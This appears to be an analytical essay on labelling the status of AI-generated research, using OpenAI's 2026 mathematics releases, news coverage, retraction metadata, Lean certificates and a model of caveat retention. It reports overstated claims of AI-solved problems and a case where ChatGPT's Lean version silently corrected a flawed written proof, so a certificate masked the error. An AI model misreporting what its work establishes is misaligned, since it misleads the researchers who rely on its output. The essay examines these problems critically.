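In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had actually found solutions already in the literature, and the post no longer exists. A label showing whether anyone had checked the proofs would not have helped, because the mistake was claiming that the solutions were new, which nobody had checked.

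OpenAI was more careful in February 2026. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's "proof attempts" at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test for AI, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI said at least five attempts were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts judged another attempt wrong, though OpenAI had been confident in it, and several were still under review. With only ten attempts, the company could describe their status in some detail and revise it as the experts replied.

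In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. These came with formal versions in Lean, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted, so their verification status was unusually strong. But the company also said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One was a bound on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of many dimensions, which relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. OpenAI later corrected its wording.

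Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity. Exaggeration in health news also often starts with the press release.

### What mathematicians asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence is a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. On 29 September 2026 it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations draw on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual procedure of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks. It makes separate recommendations for proofs that nobody understands yet.

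A week later, OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice, and it did follow some of it.

| What the group asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and called such tests important |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while exploring alternatives |
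| Publish the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing estimate |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and clearly state the status of the rest | Formalised about 42% of the main results, with a general warning about the others |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
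| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Fund work to help people understand the results, with independent bodies choosing the recipients | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The request about formalisation is the closest to a status label. The group's example was a statement that a paper is formalised except for standard results that mathematicians already accept. This is more informative than "formalised" or "not formalised", because readers learn which part of the argument they still have to trust.

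The number of failed attempts is also useful. In August, Willison complained that OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve at a similar cost. In October, readers could work out that the model had produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems it tried. A system that fails most of the time has many opportunities to produce a convincing wrong answer, so it matters a good deal how the published results were selected, although the success rate doesn't show whether a particular proof is right.

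### The release and its warning

OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each on a single problem or a group of related ones. The subjects ranged from number theory to theoretical computer science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

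In the repository's README, the introductory file that visitors see on GitHub, OpenAI stated that about 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*). That left roughly 216 families whose main result had no Lean formalisation. The warning applied equally to all of them, so readers could not use it to tell a short, routine argument from a 60-page proof that depended on other new papers.

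The 42% figure is also easy to misread, because it counts results rather than papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a "Lean" badge on each family with a formalisation. One such family contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, along with separate papers on other approximation problems. Readers can't tell from the badge which of these papers the formal proof covers.

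Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, gave a much lower figure, 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Since 42% of 372 is about 156, both figures may be based on mostly the same formal proofs, divided by different totals. Someone who takes "42% verified" to mean 42% of the manuscripts could think that almost twice as many had passed a check.

Even for the formalised results, Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems, and a certificate covers only the formal statement. They were less worried about one of the most celebrated results, a new limit on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Its formal statement was only nine lines long and used a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI had reproduced the check.

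### Three withdrawals and fourteen repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The company added an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it could not fix. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in research mathematics.

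OpenAI had withdrawn or corrected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within about a day. This is a minimum for the share that needed changes, since nobody could have read most of the papers carefully in that time. The count combines fatal errors with small improvements, so it doesn't show how many findings were wrong.

The withdrawals also exposed a weakness in labelling papers one at a time. If paper B relies on paper A, an error in A can undermine B, even if someone has checked every step that is new in B. One of the boldest claims in the release was that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. In an invented example, a reader who is 90% sure of each of the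 three papers, and treats possible errors in them as independent, should be only about 73% sure that the final claim has a sound proof (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A useful label on the 62-page paper would therefore have to include the status of the two results it depends on.

OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs to the repository as it obtained them. But as of December nobody seems to have published a count of the release's unformalised results that experts have confirmed, so most readers still have little more than the original warning to judge those results by.

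### Who passed the warning on

OpenAI was the first to leave out the warning, in its own announcement. The company said it was sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs", but it did not give the 42% figure or mention possible errors. A reporter who worked only from the announcement would have had no warning to pass on. In the research on health news, reporters hardly ever added a caveat that was missing from the press release.

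A sample of twelve news reports and expert posts from 7 to 13 October suggests that many writers looked beyond the announcement. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), in The Next Web, reported that some results without a formal version could have issues. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) put the warning in its headline. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) used a softer phrase in its subheading, saying that the findings "remain under review".

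Dent's Engadget story, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), had no caveat in its headline or summary. Information Age also put no caveat in the headline or summary of *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), but reported in the third paragraph that OpenAI had retracted or amended several papers.

The sample also includes the Retraction Watch and 金融界 articles, the first French article, the post by Leech and colleagues, and the guide on Fortnow's website. The remaining two items are Voss's *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (2026) and Actu Alt Plus's *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). The table records which caveats appeared near the top of each item, where most readers would see them.

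| Item | Date in October | Caveat in the headline | Caveat in the subheading, summary or introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin | 7 | None | A mathematician's doubt that all results were properly checked |
| Chen | 7 | Warning | Warning |
| Dent | 7 | None | None |
| TechSpot | 7 | None | Findings under review |
| *OpenAI Math Collection* | 7 | None | Warning |
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 | None | Certificate share (162 of 722) |
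| Retraction Watch | 8 | Withdrawals | Withdrawals |
| 金融界 | 9 | Withdrawals | Withdrawals |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 | None | Certificate share (42%), withdrawals and repairs |
| Voss | 10 | Withdrawals | Withdrawals |
| Actu Alt Plus | 10 | Withdrawals | Withdrawals and repairs |
| Information Age | 13 | None | None |

Ten of the twelve items had some caveat near the top, but only five had one in the headline. Four of those five headlines were about the withdrawals. Reporters can build a story around a withdrawal because it is an event, whereas a warning only qualifies a story about something else. If this pattern holds generally, readers are more likely to hear that a few AI-generated papers failed than that many others remain unchecked.

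The certificate share was the least common of the three caveats, appearing near the top of only two items, which gave different figures. It is also the most useful, because it gives readers at least a rough idea of how much remains to be checked. The caveat that "some results could have issues" could describe almost any large body of research.

This sample is not random. It leans towards technology sites and specialists, includes two small outlets twice and contains no major newspaper. Searching for news about the withdrawals also makes caveats look more common than they were. The results therefore can't show that reporters handled this release better than they handled preprints during the pandemic, when about half of the stories kept a caveat.

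Some writers added their own caveats. TechSpot explained that progress related to three of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, did not mean that OpenAI had solved all three. The Information Age article quoted ChatGPT calling one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's verdict is weak evidence about a difficult proof, and readers could not tell whether to trust the chatbot or the paper.

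### Papers that reused the results

Researchers began to use the release within weeks. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for new lemmas and techniques that might be useful elsewhere. Xie calls the results "claimed solutions" and records caveats for each family, but leaves the validity of the techniques for further study. In a new application, Xie used a lemma from a family about simple three-layer circuits to derive limits on what circuits of any fixed depth can compute. This result depends on the lemma being right, but readers at least learn where the lemma came from and that its family appears in a list of claims, not established theorems.

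Eigner and colleagues, writing about how to check AI-generated research, kept both the 42% figure and the wording of the warning. They gave the number of manuscripts as 719, the total after the three withdrawals. The November paper *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the Retraction Watch report in its references, so readers who follow them up will learn about the withdrawals.

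*Turing Agent* (2026), a paper about an AI system for formal verification, is closer to ordinary citation practice. Its reference list describes the release as 722 manuscripts in 372 families by an internal frontier model. The entry gives the manuscripts' provenance but omits that most of them lacked a formal proof and that OpenAI had withdrawn three. Specialists in formal verification probably know this already, but someone who copies the entry into a paper for a different audience would pass on the release without its warning or any mention of the withdrawals.

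Four papers are too few to estimate a retention rate. They are also unusual because they are about AI-generated mathematics, which gives their authors an obvious reason to discuss its status. A harder test will be whether authors keep the caveat when they briefly cite one of these theorems as a step in an unrelated proof.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, so anyone with the right training can look for errors without asking the author for data, permission or equipment. By contrast, the clearest evidence against the fabricated ivermectin trial was in the patient data, and the MIT preprint on AI and materials discovery was about a company that readers could not identify.

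Mathematicians can also use a program to do part of the checking. No comparable program can confirm that patients took a drug, that a survey reached the right people or that a company assigned a tool at random. A program can rerun a trial's statistical analysis, but it will get the same wrong answer if somebody invented the data.

The October release also had readers who were well placed to act on its warning. Many were professional mathematicians, who are used to doubting a proof until someone has checked it, and the fame of the problems gave them a reason to look. They could take the warning as a prompt to check the work, but a patient who reads that an AI-generated medical finding "could have issues" has no equivalent way to respond.

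Mistakes were also unlikely to hurt anyone quickly. A mathematician who relies on a false theorem usually just wastes work and may derive another false theorem. Hardly anyone has to decide at short notice whether to act on a claim about abstract geometry, as officials did with claims about COVID-19 treatments.

Even so, the number and quality of the papers made checking difficult. The Information Age article describes a senior colleague of its author who tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, they would have thrown it away. The article adds that some long, technical papers take years to review. By Actu Alt Plus's count, 560 manuscripts had no formal proof. A specialist checking one a week, which is optimistic for many of them, would need nearly eleven years of full-time work to check them all.

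A similar release in medicine or economics would need at least as much expert time, and checkers would also need the underlying data. OpenAI could publish a complete proof because a proof contains no private information. Hospitals and companies often cannot publish their records, so readers might all see a warning on an AI-generated analysis of those records but have no way to find the error.

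## How to make a label harder to lose, and how much error it would stop

OpenAI put the general warning about its October 2026 release in a README file, so a mathematician who downloaded a single manuscript could easily miss it. Other designs put the status in the text people copy, or in a record that software can look up. The designs differ mainly in what has to happen for a reader to get the finding without its status.

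| Design | Where the status is | How a reader can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | On the web page | Someone saves the PDF, takes a screenshot or extracts only the article's text |
| Wording in the title or abstract | In the words that people copy | Someone rewrites the title or the claim |
| Metadata with a persistent identifier | In a central record | Someone leaves out the identifier, or software doesn't look up and display the record |
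| Formal certificate | In a proof file that anyone can recheck | Someone describes the certificate as covering more than its formal statement |
| Screening | Nowhere, because the server doesn't post the finding | The screeners miss the problem, or the authors publish elsewhere |

### Banners and titles

A preprint server can easily put the same banner on every page, but the banner doesn't go with the finding when someone cites it elsewhere. Making the banner longer doesn't help. For example, JMIR Publications, which publishes health research, put two warnings on the page for Mohiyeddini's *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'* (2026), a preprint about AI disclosure. They tell readers that no expert has reviewed the paper, that it may contain misleading claims and that a journal may since have rejected it. The same page has a ready-made citation for authors to paste into their work, but the only sign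 of the paper's status in that citation is the name "JMIR Preprints".

A label in the title is harder to lose, because the title appears in every full reference. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, recommends adding "RETRACTED:" to the start of a retracted paper's title, including in any citation that a website offers for download. The colon prevents confusion with papers on subjects such as "Retracted Teeth". Publishers should also watermark the PDF and print the retraction date in a running header, so that someone who is forwarded only a few pages still sees the warning.

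There is little sign that a title label changes what human authors do. In ophthalmology, retracted papers had a median of one later citation whether or not the title included "retraction". Language models seem to respond more strongly to a label in front of them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes a test in which five models had to choose between the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European Union law. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage had a date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum" (an official correction), the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, and the smallest 65%. However, these labels almost revealed the answer, and many AI systems never receive such labels.

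A server could label AI-generated findings in the same way, for instance by starting the title with "Not independently checked:". The title would go out of date once somebody checked the finding, and old references would then make it seem less well checked than it was. The larger problem is that reporters and chatbots usually write their own sentence about a finding instead of copying the title. A caveat inside the abstract's main claim is more likely to survive this rewriting, but it could still be lost. Even when researchers told AI models to preserve a claim's certainty, the models changed it in about four in ten news rewrites.

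### Retraction notices as metadata

A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, is a code that leads to a paper's current page even if the web address changes. Publishers attach a software-readable record, called metadata, to the identifier. If that record includes the paper's status, one update by the publisher can reach every library catalogue, search engine and chatbot that looks it up. The label can then still be found after a claim is paraphrased, as long as the identifier stays with the claim.

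The NISO standard for retractions is the most detailed attempt to make a label harder to lose. It defines 23 metadata fields for a retracted publication, eight of them essential, and another 20 for the retraction notice. The publisher has to notify the databases that received the paper and consider notifying preprint servers, data repositories and the authors' institutions. Where feasible, it should also tell the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. A similar notice about the fabricated ivermectin trial could have reached the reviewers who pooled its results without knowing that Research Square had withdrawn it.

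The standard is voluntary. NISO has since formed a standing committee and begun collecting feedback on how to implement it, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many publishers comply. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) describes inconsistent marking across databases. It also reports that Crossref, the main agency that registers DOIs for research, has acquired the Retraction Watch database, which gives software a more authoritative place to look up retractions.

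A good central record doesn't ensure that copies have the label. The citation database OpenAlex correctly marked nearly all of the sampled retracted papers. But *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. The estimate depends on readings by a single AI model, but a modest error would not change the conclusion.

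Metadata can also mislead when a field is empty. NISO notes that a publisher may need an institution's consent before mentioning a finding of misconduct, and that people and machines may treat a missing tag as a sign that nobody has concerns. A chatbot that finds no review status should therefore report the status as unknown rather than omit it.

### Content credentials on AI media

The largest real test of machine-readable labels involves images and videos. Content Credentials are signed records of how a file was made and edited, in a format set by an industry group called C2PA. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), the signature can show that nobody has altered the protected record since signing, but it cannot reveal an edit that nobody recorded or prove that a scene really happened.

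In March 2026 a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since an audit in October 2025.

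Some labels disappeared because companies' systems were incompatible. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news standards body IPTC, reports that Meta AI used a metadata field that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised C2PA records from OpenAI but not from Google. In another case, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and all eight removed its digital marker, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube warned viewers, but they had to open the video's description to see the warning.

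A screenshot also removes the signed record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore recommends combining the record with a watermark, a pattern hidden in the image itself that can survive more processing. A watermark holds much less information, but it can point to the full record. The equivalent for research would be a short visible sentence about a finding's status, followed by an identifier that readers could use to recover the details if they were lost.

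Watermarks in AI-generated text are less useful for this purpose because they mark wording, so they are lost when a reporter describes a finding in new words. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, adds that people viewing the content learn nothing from a mark that only a detector can read. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, objects that marking any use of AI puts people who need help with English in the same category as people who use AI to deceive.

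### The AI Provenance Passport

Mohiyeddini proposes a much fuller record, called an AI Provenance Passport, for each piece of research. It would cover six subjects:

- which AI system the researchers used and how they accessed it
- what it did, at which stage, and how independently
- what data they gave it
- what they did with its output
- who checked that output and takes responsibility for it
- what protected the work's integrity, privacy and reproducibility

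The passport would have a short public summary, metadata for software and restricted evidence for auditors. Its level of detail would depend on how much the AI's work mattered to the result, how independently the AI worked and how risky the use was. Someone who used a chatbot to correct grammar would presumably have little to fill in, while an AI system's unsupervised analysis of patient records would need a long entry. Reviewers and editors would also have to record their own use of AI.

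The entry on who checked the output would help readers most, since current disclosures seldom include it. But a news story could carry at most the public summary, and few people could open the evidence behind it. Authors would also fill in much of the passport themselves, so a careless author could report a check that never took place. Mohiyeddini presents the passport as a framework to test, and wants trials to measure how accurate the entries are, how long they take to complete and whether reviewers understand them. No results from such trials seem to exist yet.

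Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper. This diagram would link each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the other claims it depends on. Ma has built only a prototype and doesn't propose it as a status label, but blueprints could be used to label claims one at a time. A reader could then see that a new theorem rests on two others that nobody has confirmed. However, an AI system can probably generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, so somebody would still have to check that the links are real.

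### What a formal certificate settles

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, describes this as moving trust from the producer to the checker.

Leaving out a certificate is also safer than leaving out a warning. Without "not peer reviewed", a finding looks more reliable than it is, whereas without "checked in Lean" it looks less reliable than it is, and a careful reader will look for a check. The greater danger with a certificate is that someone will write "verified" next to a claim it doesn't cover.

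That can happen because Lean checks a formal statement, whereas people read and repeat the statement in the paper. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a claim that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. One formal proof treated 0.37 as exact and refuted the claim, while another treated it as rounded and confirmed the claim. Both proofs were correct, and choosing between them required knowing what the author meant.

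The written argument and the formal proof can also differ when the final theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they told ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean certified the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

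Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". One lemma, a smaller result used in the written proof, controls m derivatives (rates of change) of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written lemma is false. But a mathematician who used the lemma in other work would be relying on a statement that the Lean code doesn't verify.

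AI systems can look for such mismatches, and ChatGPT also found the extra derivative in this case, but they can't find them all. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the paper. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry similarly say that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI checking.

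### "Agent-reviewed"

OpenAI made this comparison easier when it published ten AI-generated results in August 2026. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, but a file called formalization.yaml listed the 12 main formal statements, the location of each proof and the axioms it used, so a mathematician could check the translation of the main claims by reading those statements. According to noze, the main proof files used only Lean's three standard axioms and never used "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

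The file also listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", which noze took to mean that peer review had yet to begin. This is a status label that software can read, and it is more informative than "AI-generated" because it describes the checking. However, readers can't tell from it which agent reviewed the work or what that agent looked for. The TauCetiProject, a separate Lean project, tells its AI reviewers to look for formal statements that misrepresent the original or are true only because they are empty. Another agent might confirm only that the code runs.

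The human equivalent has a clearer meaning. Under a proposed *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, an independent Lean expert must judge the code satisfactory on several criteria, including accuracy. The expert must be named, either directly or through an established body, so readers would know whom to ask. Review by AI agents is cheaper, but Eigner and colleagues point out that two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. They cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, in which other AI systems did most of the checking for meaning. Many of its formal statements were still wrong.

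Readers could also easily miss the label. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the model had formalised each argument and that the company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, but it didn't mention the review status. Readers had to open the file on GitHub to find it.

### Holding findings back

Preprint servers can keep some findings from circulating without a label by not posting them. bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers before posting them and leave some research to be released after peer review. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section adopted a narrower version of this rule, accepting survey articles, which review existing work, only if they have already passed peer review. Ma notes that the change was a response to AI tools that made such articles quick to write.

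No study seems to have measured how much error this kind of screening stops, and some famous errors got past it. bioRxiv posted the preprint about HIV-like insertions in the coronavirus, and Research Square posted the fabricated ivermectin trial, although both servers checked for unfounded medical claims. A screener doing a short check can recognise a dangerous claim more easily than invented data.

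Screening also delays sound findings, and more patients would have died if the dexamethasone trial's results had been withheld until a journal published them. A server's rules apply only to that server. OpenAI published its October manuscripts through its own GitHub page, where no outside screener could hold them back. A company could still adopt its own rule, such as releasing no AI-generated medical finding until an independent expert has examined the data. The case for such a rule is strongest where a mistake could hurt people and a few weeks' delay would not.

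### A rough estimate

Suppose a wrong finding passes through n retellings before it reaches someone who might act on it. Let s be the retention rate at each retelling and h the share of users who hold back or check the finding when they see the label. The share of all users who see the label and are careful is then:

C = s1 × s2 × ... × sn × h

With three retellings, a retention rate of 0.55 each time and h = 0.5, C is 0.55³ × 0.5, or about 8%. Raising the retention rate to 0.9 raises C to about 36%. The 0.55 is close to the share of pandemic news stories that kept some caveat, but that share covers a single retelling, and the caveat was often only the word "preprint". The other numbers are assumptions.

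The table shows how C changes under other assumptions. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest of the first row.

| Assumption | C if average retention is 0.55 | C if average retention is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three retellings, h = 0.5 | 8% | 36% |
| Only one retelling | 28% | 45% |
| Only a tenth of users act on the label (h = 0.1) | 2% | 7% |
| A fifth of users who didn't receive the label find it by following a link | 17% | 39% |
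| Half of the chains of retellings always keep the label | 25% | 38% |
| Only a tenth of users would act before a correction reaches them | 1% | 4% |

Over several retellings, better retention can achieve more than better wording. With a retention rate of 0.55, C would be 17% even if every user who saw the label heeded it. Software doesn't guarantee a high retention rate. A label that passed through three systems, each with LinkedIn's 67% success rate in the March audit, would reach about 30% of users.

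The value of h may be the most optimistic assumption. In the experiments on ordinary readers, no label clearly changed what people supported, shared or planned to do. Specialists may respond more, especially if checking is part of their job. C also includes people who would have held back without a label. If a fifth of users would have done so, the label accounts for only 5 of the 8 percentage points, and 22 of the 36.

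Links help most when retellings often lose the label. In the fourth row, a fifth of the users who have not received the label click through to the source, which doubles C at the lower retention rate but barely changes it at the higher one. This gain depends on every retelling keeping a usable link and the linked page showing the current status. The congressional briefing's link to the MIT preprint, for example, did not go to arXiv.

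Losses are also likely to be correlated, because careful people often get their information from other careful people. In the fifth row, half of the chains keep the label at every retelling. At the lower average rate, 0.55, the other half have only a one in ten chance of keeping it at each retelling. About half of all users then see the label, compared with 17% when every retelling has the same chance of losing it. The users who gain may be specialists who needed the warning least. Losses are correlated in a different way when hundreds of stories copy one press release, because nearly all readers miss the label if the release omits it. The long-run average may be the same, but the share of readers who see the label on any one finding is much closer to all or none.

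The estimate also applies to sound findings, because users who hold back when they see a label will do so whether or not the finding is wrong. This does little harm if they respond with a quick check, but a lot if they refuse a treatment that works.

Finally, a label can do little if someone corrects the error before most people act. In the table's last row, nine in ten users hear of the correction in time, so the label can help only the remaining tenth. The HIV preprint was withdrawn in two days, so a label could have prevented little error among scientists who followed the discussion. A label could have mattered more for the ivermectin trial, which stayed online for about eight months.
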